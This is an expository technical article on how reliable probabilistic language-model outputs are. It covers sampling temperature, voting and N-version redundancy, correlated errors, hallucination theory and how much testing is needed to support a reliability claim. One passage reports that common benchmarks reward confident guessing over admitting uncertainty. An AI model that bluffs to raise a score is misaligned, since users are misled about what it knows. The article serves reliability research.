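# Error tolerance and verifiability of probabilistic AI outputs

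## What counts as an error, a fault and a check

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing what comes next at random, with weighted odds. People use such models to answer questions, write software and summarise records, and increasingly to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Because the choices are random, the same request can produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer another, even if the model has not changed. Other wrong answers recur every time the request is made.

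Long before language models existed, engineers dealt with unreliable machinery by running several copies and taking the majority result, testing against a specification, and finding and replacing broken parts. How far these methods apply to language models depends on what kinds of errors the models make and whether anyone can tell, with reasonable effort, that a particular output is wrong. Some terms need defining first, because engineers who build fault-tolerant computers and researchers who study language models use the same words for different things.

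### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: if token *i* has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. The software divides every score by the temperature, T, before the softmax, according to the programming tutorial site Real Python.

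Suppose somebody asks for the capital of Australia, and only two tokens have any real chance: Canberra with 60% and Sydney with 40%, at a temperature of 1. (The figures are invented.) Changing the temperature raises the odds between the two to the power 1/T. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, so Canberra now comes up 69% of the time. At 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, and Canberra comes up 98% of the time. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the likeliest token, a procedure known as greedy decoding. (Even then the outputs can differ from run to run, for reasons that belong with the experiments on repeated runs.)

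If Sydney, the wrong answer, starts with 60% instead, the same reduction in temperature raises its probability to 98%. A low temperature makes the model's most likely answer more frequent, whether or not it is correct. *Temperature*, an explanatory page from the French laboratory Mistral AI, associates low values with a focus on accuracy, but that holds only when the most likely answer is also the right one.

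In practice, an answer takes many draws, and a model that writes out pages of working first may draw thousands of tokens. Each token changes the probabilities of everything after it, so a single softmax doesn't give the probability of a particular final answer. The practical way to estimate that probability is to run the request many times and count how often the answer appears.

### Errors that come and go, and errors that return

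If Canberra has a probability of 60% and Sydney 40%, a user who asks ten times can expect to read "Sydney" about four times. This is sampling variation, meaning that the outputs differ although the model and the input are the same. A second or third attempt would probably expose the errors it produces here. If Sydney instead has a probability of 98%, there is an 82% chance that all ten attempts give Sydney. That would be a repeated error, and asking again would only give the user misplaced confidence.

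*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines this more strictly. They take the model's greedy answer to a question and, if it is wrong, draw 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 mean the same as the greedy answer, they call the error self-consistent; if any differs, they call it inconsistent. The classification depends partly on these settings. A wrong answer that the model gives in 95% of attempts will appear in all 15 draws only 46% of the time, so the same error could be classed either way, and a lower temperature would make more errors count as self-consistent. For most purposes a looser definition works better, in which a repeated error is a wrong answer that one model gives in most or all of its attempts.

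### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary for unreliable computers comes from dependability engineering, which studies when people can justifiably rely on a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service the user receives deviates from correct service.

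If a programmer writes "more than 100 units" where the tariff has "100 units or more", the billing program contains a fault, which lies dormant until a customer uses exactly 100 units. The program then stores the wrong rate (an error) and, if nothing overwrites it, prints a wrong bill (a failure). Many errors never cause a failure. When a component does fail, its failure is a fault in the larger system around it. For example, a wrong answer from a language model is a failure of the model and a fault in a travel-booking program that acts on the answer.

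Researchers on language models usually skip the step between fault and failure. When Tan and colleagues write "error", they mean a wrong answer, which Avižienis and colleagues would call a failure. From here on, "error" means a wrong output, judged against what the task required, as is usual for language models. "Fault" keeps roughly its engineering meaning, a cause that an engineer could in principle locate.

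Judging an output against its task requires a standard. In *A Survey of Software Fault Tolerance Techniques*, Smith (1988) measures failure against an authoritative specification and, following Lee and Morgan, adds that a failure counts even if nobody notices it, as long as strictly applying the specification could reveal it. Avižienis and colleagues note that an output can comply with the written specification and still be unacceptable because the specification was bad, so they allow that failures "can be subjective and disputable". Both situations occur with language models. If a model names Australia's capital, anyone can check the answer in an atlas. There is no comparable reference for a lease summary written for an elderly relative, and two careful readers may disagree on whether a missing clause makes the summary wrong.

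### What a fault could be in a language model

Smith also defines a fault formally. The intended system is a machine M with the right rules for moving from state to state, and the system actually built is M′. The fault is the difference between M and M′. The programmer repairs the system by editing M′ until that difference disappears.

Nobody has M for a language model. Its behaviour comes from weights, billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, and no engineer wrote down what the correct weights would be. We can establish that "Sydney" is wrong, but we have no correct weights to compare with the model's own.

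The error still has several possible causes. If the model gave the right answer a 60% probability, an unlucky draw seems enough to explain the error, although the drawing mechanism worked exactly as designed. If it gave the wrong answer, Sydney, 98%, the draw explains almost nothing, and the cause is more likely to be in the weights and the training that produced them. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data, or biases from the later, supervised stage of training, may cause such errors, but they tested neither idea and call for controlled experiments. Sometimes the cause is outside the model, such as a prompt that lacked a necessary fact or a search tool that supplied an outdated page. These are faults in the ordinary sense, and someone can find and fix them. The decision to use the model where nobody would look at its output can also count as a fault,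 since Avižienis and colleagues include developers' bad decisions among faults.

The words "adjudged or hypothesized" in the definition of a fault allow for all of this. A fault is a cause that somebody settles on, and in practice people tend to settle on one they can change. For many repeated errors, they may have no such cause to point to, only a hypothesis about training.

Avižienis and colleagues also call a fault solid if engineers can trigger it reproducibly and elusive if they cannot. A language model's repeated errors resemble those caused by solid faults, and its intermittent errors resemble those caused by elusive ones. Engineers use identical copies to tolerate physical faults, assuming that hardware components fail independently. Returning to an earlier state and trying again has proved adequate for elusive software faults, but solid ones need versions that different people designed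 and wrote separately. The comparison with language models is loose because an elusive software fault has definite trigger conditions that are hard to recreate, whereas sampling from a language model is deliberately random.

### Five systems compared

The table sets language models beside four older sources of error. Its entries describe the usual case, and most of them have exceptions.

| System | Where errors come from | Does the error recur on the same input? | Do copies err independently? | Does an error announce itself? | Can someone repair it at the source? |
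|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware component | Wear, radiation, production defects, sometimes poor design | Often after lasting damage; seldom after a passing disturbance | Largely, for physical faults; no, for a design fault or a shared power surge | Sometimes, through built-in checks or plain silence | Yes, by replacing the part |
| Conventional program | Mistakes in design and coding | Usually; some faults need a rare combination of conditions | No, every copy contains the same bug | Sometimes, through a crash or message; a wrong number looks like any other | Yes, once someone finds the bug |
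| Randomised algorithm | An unlucky random number, in a method with a proven limit on error | Only by chance, if each run uses fresh random numbers | Yes, if their random numbers are independent | No, not within a single run | No need: more runs lower the error rate |
| Person | Slips, misconceptions, bad decisions, lack of competence | A slip seldom, a misconception often | Partly; people with the same schooling share misconceptions | Sometimes, through hesitation or second thoughts | Partly, by teaching |
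| Language model | The draw, the learned weights, gaps in the input | Sometimes | The draws are independent, the weights identical | Seldom; right and wrong answers read equally fluently | Rarely in isolation; retraining alters many answers at once |

Of the four, the randomised algorithm looks most like a language model because both draw at random, but only the algorithm has a proven limit on its chance of error. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to find out whether a large number is prime, picks a random number and does a calculation with it. If the number under test is not prime, one run will miss this at most a quarter of the time. The limit holds for *every* non-prime number, so the chance that ten runs all miss it is less than one in a million. No theorem limits a language model's chance of error on a given question. If a model gives Sydney a 98% probability when asked for the capital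 of Australia, ten more draws will mostly produce Sydney again, not Canberra. The theory of redundancy covers when repetition and voting do help.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones, which don't. The warning mechanism can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. A wrong sentence from a language model is normally an unsignalled failure of content. It arrives on time, is grammatical and looks like the other sentences.

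### Checking, measuring and explaining

People who ask for assurance about a model may want to know whether a particular answer is right, how often the model goes wrong, or why it produced the answer it did. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others.

An error rate describes a system's performance on a population of tasks. If a model misreads one invoice in a hundred, a clerk with a single invoice cannot tell from that rate whether the model misread hers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone also cannot distinguish an agent (a model that carries out tasks in steps, using software tools) that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They therefore run each task several times, take the share p of successes, compute (2p − 1)² and average the result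 over the tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of attempts. One always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two, so it scores 1. The other succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so it scores 0.36. An operator could avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it always fails, while retrying a failed task may help with the second.

An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score measures consistency, not correctness. There is some evidence that greater consistency can even accompany lower correctness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts with how vulnerable they were to known medical mistakes. Across 440 model-concept pairs, and at equal benchmark performance, the more consistent models were more vulnerable. The pattern comes from differences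 between models. Within one model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur, so the finding may help a hospital choose a model but will not help a doctor judge a particular answer.

A model is well calibrated if, as Rabanser and colleagues put it, answers given with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. Like a check, a stated confidence applies to a single output, but we can only tell whether the model is well calibrated by measuring its accuracy over a large batch of outputs.

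Explaining an answer is different from checking it. Suppose a model, when asked for Australia's capital, answered "Sydney" because its training text mentions Sydney far more often than Canberra. That explanation would faithfully describe what produced the answer, but the answer would still be wrong. A mathematician can also check a proof line by line and accept it without knowing how the model found it. When users ask a model to show its working, they may want evidence for the answer or a report on the process, and a text that serves one purpose can be useless for the other. Someone who suspects discrimination in loan decisions needs the report on the process, because a decision that seems justified by the applicant's finances may have been made for a forbidden reason.

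### Who does the checking, and with what

Whether a check is practical depends on who is doing it. The *user* has the request and the answer, can ask again and can look things up, but often asked because they did not know the answer. A *domain expert*, such as a doctor or a structural engineer, can judge the content, but usually has limited time and cannot see the model's settings or its other attempts. The *affected person*, such as an applicant turned down by a bank, may see only the decision and may not learn that a model was involved. But that person may know facts that nobody else involved knows, for instance that the debt in the file belongs to someone else with the same name.

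A *developer* can be the laboratory that trained the model or a company that builds a product on it. The laboratory has the weights, the training data and the records of use. The company works through a programming interface, where it can repeat a request thousands of times and keep the results, but otherwise it sees only what the laboratory chooses to expose. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, a guide for such companies, allows requests to set the temperature or top_p, a related setting that also narrows the draw, or to ask for the probabilities of the output tokens, only when the model's reasoning is off. Otherwise, such requests return an error. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, reasoning is always on in that model, and the interface returns the reasoning text empty by default. Real Python reports that Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature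 other than 1, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the sampling settings as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. A company that can't change these settings can still measure sampling variation by repeating requests, but it cannot turn that variation down.

An *auditor* examines the system on behalf of a board, a regulator or a court. The auditor works with documents, logs and perhaps permission to run tests, which the developer provides voluntarily or because the law requires it.

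An *automatic checker* is a procedure, such as a set of software tests, a proof checker or a second model, that passes any output meeting a given criterion. It can be run repeatedly with little effort. In Smith's example of how this can go wrong, someone correctly proves that a sorting program always returns an ordered list, but doesn't prove that the list contains the same items as the input.

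## Theory: when repeating and voting reduce errors

When nobody can check an answer directly, the obvious substitute is to do the work several times and compare the results. Short proofs show when this helps, but their conditions deserve the most attention because a language model meets only some of them.

### Parts, jurors and repeated runs

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from parts that each give the wrong signal with a small probability ε. One of his designs does every step three times and sends the three results to a voting part, which passes on the majority signal. Suppose each incoming signal is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two of the three are then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting part is as unreliable as everything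 else, so its own output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If parts fail 1% of the time and the incoming signals are wrong 10% of the time, one vote among three signals lowers the error to 3.7%. A second round, on three such outputs, lowers it to 1.4%. Further rounds bring it to just over 1% but no lower, because the last voting part still fails 1% of the time. If parts fail more than one time in six, the design is useless, because the error rate drifts towards 50% despite repeated voting. Von Neumann got below the limit set by the last part by carrying each signal on a bundle of many wires and never reducing the bundle to a single wire inside the machine. Similarly, if a second language model has to decide which of several free-text answers agree, its mistakes limit what the vote can achieve.

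The Marquis de Condorcet published a related theorem about juries in 1785. An odd number of jurors vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and they err independently. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. With p at 60%, a jury of five is right 68% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single juror, and a large enough jury is almost certainly wrong.

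Computer scientists use the same arithmetic, which they call amplification, to make randomised algorithms reliable. If an algorithm gives a wrong yes or no at most one third of the time, a standard inequality shows that the majority of n runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−n/18), so 249 runs push the chance of error below one in a million. As with the Miller–Rabin test, this works only if the one-third limit holds for every input and each run uses fresh random numbers.

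With some care, an operator can usually get fresh draws from a language model. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, and so does using a service that stores answers and returns them to later users. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation doesn't give a fresh draw either, because the model then computes its probabilities from text that includes its first answer. The condition about every input is harder to meet, because a language model's error can be measured as an average over many questions but has no proven limit for a given question.

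### Questions of unequal difficulty

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability 0.8 on half of them and 0.4 on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, the same as the Condorcet jurors' above. The table compares the accuracy of a majority vote among the model's repeated answers to each question with the accuracy an operator would expect if the model had a 60% chance of being right on every question.

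| Number of votes | Easier half right | Harder half right | All questions right | Expected if every question had a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 63% | 68% |
| 9 | 98% | 27% | 62% | 73% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15% | 58% | 85% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 51% | 98% |

Five votes raise accuracy by three percentage points, but accuracy falls with more than five. As the number of votes grows, the model gets the easier half right and the harder half wrong, so accuracy approaches 50%. An operator who knew only the average accuracy would expect 98% from 101 votes but get 51%.

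In this example, the attempts are independent once the question is fixed, and they are linked only because they all answer the same question. Suppose the user learns from another source that the model's first answer was wrong. Three quarters of the wrong answers come from the harder half of the questions, so this question is probably a hard one, and a second attempt has a 50% chance of being right instead of 60%.

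Voting can work even when most individual answers are wrong, because the wrong answers may differ from one another. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong ones have 10% each, the right answer is still the most common and will win with enough votes. If one wrong answer has 45%, that answer will win instead. Adding votes therefore works much like lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. It removes errors that come from an unlucky draw, but it makes a wrong answer more frequent if that answer is already the most common one.

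### Program versions from separate teams

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, since copies of a program all contain the same bug. To address this, Avižienis and a colleague had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system takes the majority output. Avižienis later formalized the expected benefit, as Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. If the versions fail rarely and independently, the chance that a majority fails shrinks exponentially as the number of versions grows.

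In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that separate teams are not enough to make versions fail independently. They gave every input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on x. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The probability of a joint failure, averaged over all inputs, is then

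E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is how often both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so two programs will usually fail together more often than that, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other.

Say that 2% of a company's invoices contain an awkward case, such as a refund in a foreign currency. Half of all programmers would get it wrong, and everyone handles the other invoices correctly. A single program then fails on 1% of invoices. Under independence two programs would fail together on 0.01% of invoices, but here they do so on 0.5%, fifty times as often. A majority of three programs is wrong on half of the awkward invoices, so the three together also fail on 1% of all invoices, and the company has paid for two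 extra programs without gaining anything. (This supposes that failing programs print the same wrong amount. If they print different ones, the comparison at least raises an alarm.)

Ron and colleagues suggest that some inputs would be hard for everyone because all the teams share a specification, which is bound to be incomplete or ambiguous somewhere, and because programmers with the same training, programming language or reference books misread it in the same way. John Knight and Nancy Leveson observed joint failures of this sort among human programmers in 1986.

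Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately work by different methods. An input then has one difficulty under method A and another under method B, and a program of each kind fails with probability

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is a covariance, so unlike a variance it can be negative. If method A makes foreign refunds hard and method B makes leap-year dates hard, each program might fail on 1% of invoices while the two never fail on the same one, which is better than if their failures were independent. Even without a negative covariance, there is a smaller benefit: if pairs of programs made by method A fail together as often as pairs made by method B, a mixed pair fails together no more often than a pair made by one method. In practice, nobody can determine the covariance from a description of the two methods. Someone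 has to measure it, or have a good reason to think that programs from the two methods fail on different inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to repeated answers from one language model, with θ(x) as the probability of a wrong answer to question x. In the example with two kinds of question, the variance of θ is 0.04, so two attempts are both wrong on 20% of the questions, instead of the 16% expected if errors were independent. Littlewood and Miller's formula applies to answers from different models. Models trained on much the same web pages seem unlikely to have a negative covariance, but only measurements can confirm this guess.

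### A ceiling on choosing among answers

These formulas describe pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a limit for groups of any size, without assuming independence. Let β be the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every member of the group is wrong. A method that selects one member's answer can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, because when every member is wrong, it has only wrong answers to select from.

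The limit applies to majority votes and to routers, which are programs that send each question to the model they predict will do best. It also applies to cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and an expensive one takes over if the cheap one's confidence is low. Chen credits the idea to Ludmila Kuncheva's 2004 textbook on combining pattern classifiers, which describes an imaginary "oracle" that is right whenever at least one member is right. The oracle's accuracy equals the limit and exceeds the best single member's accuracy by that member's error rate minus β.

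If five attempts by the model in the table are treated as a group, all five are wrong on 3.9% of the questions, so the ceiling is 96%, but the majority vote reaches only 63%. On the harder questions, the right answer appears at least once in five attempts 92% of the time, but it seldom has the majority. A good checker, such as a thorough set of software tests, could pick it out, whereas a vote depends only on how often each answer appears. As Chen notes, a small β means only that the ceiling is high. An operator still needs a way to tell which member is right.

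The proof doesn't cover methods that produce an answer none of the members gave. If three models estimate the weight of a bridge at 90, 95 and 115 tonnes and the true figure is 100, all three are wrong and their average is right. Averages have a limit of their own, which Chen restates from older work on statistics and investment. Suppose the estimates have no bias in common, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of k estimates then has a mean squared error of

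σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of estimates only halves the squared error. The ceiling of 1 − β also does not apply to a model that merges several written drafts into a new one, though merging can introduce errors into a correct draft.

### Why pairwise correlation does not determine β

The correlation between pairs of errors is therefore the right thing to measure for averages. According to Chen, people who combine language models by voting or routing usually report it too, but there it can mislead them, because with three or more models the error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine β.

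Comparing two groups of three models shows why. The models answer yes-or-no questions, which are divided into four equal batches. In each group, every model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, as two independent models would be.

| Batch | Group A: models that are wrong | Group B: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
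| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 |

Comparing the models two at a time gives identical figures for both groups. In group A at least one model is always right, so β is 0. In group B all three models fail on the first batch, so β is 1/4. If the three models were fully independent, β would be ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. Chen's proof uses the same two extreme cases, and mixtures of them give every value in between.

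The example also shows that β alone predicts little about how accurate a vote will be. Group A could in principle reach 100%, but its majority is right only on the first batch, which is 25% of the questions. Group B's majority is right on the other three batches, so it reaches its ceiling of 75%.

With larger groups the pairwise figures become even less informative. Chen considers a mixture in which a share π of the questions defeats every model at once, while on the rest each model errs independently with probability α₀. For a group of m models,

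β = π + (1 − π) α₀^m

If π is 2% and α₀ is 10%, a single model errs on 11.8% of the questions, and the correlation between two models' errors is about 0.15, which looks harmless. Three models are all wrong on 2.1% of the questions and ten models on 2.0%, and adding more models never brings the figure below 2%. If ten models with the same error rate erred independently, they would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a billion. The Gaussian copula, a common statistical shortcut, estimates joint errors from the individual error rates and the pairwise correlation. Chen proves that in this mixture the copula's estimate of β shrinks towards zero as the group grows, although the true value stays above π. The dependable way to find β is to give all the models the same questions, grade the answers and count the questions that every model got wrong.

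### Errors from training that works as designed

Some questions may be unanswerable for every model because the text they all learned from lacked the necessary fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model will then produce plausible falsehoods, which they call hallucinations, even if training works exactly as designed and the training text contains no errors. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same argument with new examples in a later version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

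They begin with pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits the model's probabilities to a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare the task of generating a true statement with the task of recognising one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and drawn as often as they occur in the training text, the other half drawn evenly from all plausible falsehoods. The model can sort this pile. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, the statement counts as accepted, and otherwise as rejected. Their theorem connects the two tasks:

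generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense, as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The proof follows from the threshold. The model gives each falsehood it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so its probability of generating an accepted falsehood is at least the share of all falsehoods that it accepts. The valid statements it rejects are training text below the threshold, and a calibrated model puts the same total probability below the threshold as the training text does. At most |V| valid statements fall there, with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so they can hold only a little of that total and the rest must go to falsehoods.

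Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining. If it were large, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would fit the training text better, and training should already have made that adjustment. They reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

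Birthdays are the standard example, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. When a model has to sort true dates from false ones for a birthday that the training text never mentions, it can only guess. Its sorting error is therefore near one half. Since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, |V|/|E| is small, and the lower limit on the model's generation error is near one. The paper's rule of thumb for arbitrary facts follows from this. After pretraining, the hallucination rate should be at least the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The share that occurs once is used to estimate the share that is missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

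The exact version of the rule subtracts several corrections. The largest is often (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples this is about 0.12, which removes more than half of the 20%, but with a billion it is 0.005. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate close to the bound, so for large N the bound cannot be much higher.

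Voting cannot supply a fact that the model never saw, but disagreement among its answers may reveal that the fact is missing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Other errors have a different cause and look more stable. When they asked the same model ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the word contains one. They attribute this to a poor model of the task, since a language model reads tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A simpler example is an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the two before it. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the deciding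 word lies too far back. If half the sentences are about women and half about men, it must be wrong at least half the time, however often it is run.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to stop it from making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used this grading. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so the same guess would lose 2.6 points on average.

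In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini's error rate was over three quarters, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. They also tested repetition on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and withheld the answer if it judged that the two answers disagreed. This produced fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who adopted the method would score lower on any ranking by accuracy.

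Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. The theorem concerns pretrained models, and its lower bound on errors weakens as δ, the measure of miscalibration, grows. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, so the theorem implies only that it is badly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a wider audience, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The 20% in the birthday example therefore doesn't predict the error rate of a chatbot that has had further training and can search the web.

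The proofs also depend on how one defines a fact. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine a theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024) about a model that produces statements without a prompt. In that theorem, a statement counts as true if it can occur in the source of the training text, even if it is false in the real world. The theorem also assumes that true statements are rare among all possible ones, and that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. This last assumption suits birthdays well but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can give correct sums that no training text contains.

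Kalai and Vempala's basic bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless they add a further assumption. Das and Srivastava show, under the same definition of truth, that if a model ever produces statements from outside its training data, it will with high probability also hallucinate. They call this property innovation. Neither more data alone nor giving up calibration prevents the errors. A model that only repeats its training text avoids hallucination, but few people would find it useful.

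The argument about scoring is less firmly established than the one about pretraining. Guessing provably raises the expected score when wrong answers carry no penalty, but no theorem shows that this accounts for most of the errors that survive later training. That depends on how strongly laboratories let test scores guide their choices. Xing, in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, agrees that the tests reward guessing but doubts that better tests would change much. Xing argues that consumers want confident answers to any question, and that a model needs more computing power to work out whether it is certain enough than to guess. This objection applies mainly to consumer products. A hospital or a bank, where a wrong answer may be far worse than none, would have reason to ask for stricter scoring and pay for the extra computation.

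## Theory: how much testing can support a reliability claim

A hospital that asks for fewer wrong answers will also want to know how many remain. The usual way to find out is to test the system and count its errors. The reliability claim that the count can support depends on how many trials there were and how the testers chose them. Counting errors also requires someone who can recognise a wrong answer.

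### What one passed test is worth

A conventional program that calculates an invoice correctly once will normally do so every time, so one test of that invoice is enough. A language model with a 10% chance of getting the invoice wrong will pass a single test nine times out of ten, and may still fail on the next run. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same prompts through models many times. Safety failures, such as not refusing a harmful request, occurred in about 5.5% of runs even at a temperature of zero. The paper concludes that testing each prompt once understates the risk. A single run will usually miss a low-probability error on any one prompt, but running each of a large number of fresh prompts once gives an unbiased estimate of the average error rate.

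Conventional programs have error rates too, because nobody knows which input will arrive next. With a language model, chance enters twice, through the request and through the draw. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, define the failure rate over both:

μ = E[P(wrong answer | x)], with x drawn from P

Here P is the distribution of requests, or how often each kind occurs. The error rate is the average over P of the difficulty θ(x) from Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The same model has a different error rate under a different P or a stricter definition of a wrong answer. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats reliability as relative to a pattern of use and a stated definition of failure, not as a property of the model alone.

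### The rule of three

Suppose each trial takes a fresh request from P and one fresh answer. Each trial then goes wrong with the same probability p, however unequal the requests are in difficulty, and the chance that n trials in a row contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and limited it to series of more than 30 patients. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such series would be free of errors. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n.

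| Error rate to support | Error-free trials needed | Time at one second per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

A single error among the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials. The system also has to be considerably better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. The chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an error is only 5% if the true error rate is 1 in 10,000, and 74% if it is 1 in 100,000.

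*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates written descriptions into a formal language for engineering designs, retrying until the output conforms to the language's rules. The final output conformed in all 604 cases, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5%. The paper limits this figure to cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and four models. The figure also covers only conformance, and a conforming design can still misrepresent the description.

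### One failure in a billion hours

The requirement most often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They did not think the requirement excessive, since an aircraft has many critical systems, but they doubted whether anyone could show that a system met it.

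In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system against a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target runs for about ten billion hours between failures, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

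Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. An observer with no prior opinion watches a program run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand. To have a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure. A strong prior belief in the program's reliability would shorten the test, but then most of the assurance comes from that belief. In one example, an observer who tests for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must believe the median is roughly a million hours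 before testing begins.

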